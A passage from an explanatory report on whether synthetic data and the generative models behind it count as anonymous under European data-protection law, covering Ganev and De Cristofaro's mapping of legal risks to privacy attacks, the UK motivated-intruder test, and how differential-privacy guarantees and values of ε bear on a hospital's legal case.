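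According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the opinion calls for assessments that consider direct access to the model and current attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. They object that it does not explain how these attacks relate to the three risks from 2014, or how much prior knowledge an attacker should be assumed to have.

### Should the assessment centre on the model?

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that a legal assessment should start with the model and, by extension, every dataset it could generate. Their reasons are that the model processes personal data during training, that nobody knows how much of this data it retains, and that many products now give customers access to it. They match each legal risk with an attack:

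| Risk in the 2014 opinion | Attack | What the attacker tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing | Find outputs that depend heavily on one person's record |
| Linkability | Membership inference | Connect a known record to the training data |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Learn an unknown detail of a training record |

They consider reconstruction relevant to all three risks. A successful attack is evidence that a risk remains, but a failed one does not prove the model is anonymous. They set no success rate above which a model counts as personal data, and they name no specific published attack that a hospital could run to test for singling out.

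Ganev and De Cristofaro's mapping predates the Board's new criteria and doesn't quite fit them. It places membership inference under linkability, while the draft places it under No Inference. This makes little practical difference, because failing either criterion leads to further analysis.

Their argument is harder to make when a hospital publishes one table and destroys the model. The two conditions in the 2024 opinion no longer apply, because nobody can inspect or query the model. Under the 2026 draft, the hospital does not have to assess data for people who have no realistic access to it. Attacks on the model would also overstate the risk, since they can find leaks that attacks on the synthetic tables miss, as in the audit of MST.

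The argument is still partly right, because the synthetic table may contain patients' details from the training data even though the hospital has destroyed the model. Checking only the finished table cannot rule this out. The hospital should test the whole procedure of training, sampling and release against attackers who see only the tables. It has no reason to treat the destroyed model as a published one.

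The destruction has to be complete, because the hospital can rebuild the model exactly if it keeps the patient records, the code and the random seeds used in training. The Board also expects organisations to keep records of how they anonymised data and tested the result. The hospital can keep the settings and test results for this purpose without keeping the seeds.

### Is re-identification "virtually impossible"?

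Di Girolamo, Hledik and Pagano (2024), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested software for the EU's Data Hub, which offers financial firms synthetic versions of data that supervisors collect. They claim, much more boldly, that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible" (quoted in Ganev and De Cristofaro). They reason that synthesis reduces the original data to a limited set of parameters and builds a new dataset from them, so the original observations are "simply no longer there".

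This shows that the rows are new, but they may still reveal information about the old ones. Even one parameter, such as an exact mean, can expose a patient, and a large neural network can store whole records. The claim may be true of the software and data that the researchers tested, but attacks on other generators show that it is not true in general.

The European Commission's *Data Hub* is also less open than the claim seems to allow. Firms have to request access and cannot share the datasets outside their organisation, though the Commission may have reasons other than privacy for these rules.

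Legal scholars disagree as well. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite one work that classifies synthetic data as anonymous and another that classifies it as personal, pseudonymous or anonymous depending on how easily people can be identified. Synthetic data can have legal value even when its anonymity is in doubt. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB recommends that developers consider synthetic data as a way to collect and keep less personal data.

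### The motivated intruder

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, organisations answer this with the motivated-intruder test, in which they imagine a competent person with appropriate resources who sets out to identify someone. Under this test, as under the Board's warning about motives, a hospital can't argue that nobody would bother to identify anyone.

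What the intruder can use depends on the form of release. If the hospital publishes one table, the intruder has that table and any other available information, such as public records. If a vendor sells query access, the intruder can buy it. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that distance tests do not meet this standard because they score a particular dataset without simulating an attempt to identify someone.

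Differential privacy assumes a stronger opponent than this, so a suitable guarantee also covers the motivated intruder.

### What a DP guarantee adds to a legal case

With a DP guarantee, the hospital does not have to predict what other information outsiders hold. The guarantee covers the most unusual patient as well as the average one, which matters because one identifiable patient is enough to make the table personal data. New attacks and outside data leaks don't weaken it, so the hospital has less to fear from the periodic reassessments that the Board recommends. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the ICO suggests combining synthetic data with differential privacy to protect outliers. They conclude that differential privacy, properly applied, can reduce all three legal risks enough for both models and datasets to count as anonymous.

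They also report that researchers and regulators have not agreed on how low ε must be. Many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, and at ε = 20 one patient's record could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 485 million.

Agreeing on a value of ε would not solve the problem, because the legal test is how likely an outsider is to identify someone, while ε limits how much a person's record can change what the outsider sees. To relate the two, the hospital has to estimate the outsider's chance of identifying someone without the release. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, a 1% chance could rise to at most 1.7% at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 10. A regulator might well accept 1.7% as insignificant. At 29%, the hospital would need other evidence, such as the results of attacks by realistic intruders, that the actual risk is much lower. A table with a large ε, or none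 at all, is still not personal data if outsiders have no realistic way to identify anyone.

The same ε can also describe different levels of protection, depending on choices such as whether the guarantee protects a whole person or a single document, and which datasets count as neighbouring. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite guidelines on these choices from the US standards institute NIST, SP 800-226. The guidelines have no legal force in Europe, but they help explain what an ε means. A hospital that cites ε = 1 in its legal file should state its choices, add up the privacy loss from its other releases and include an audit of the software.
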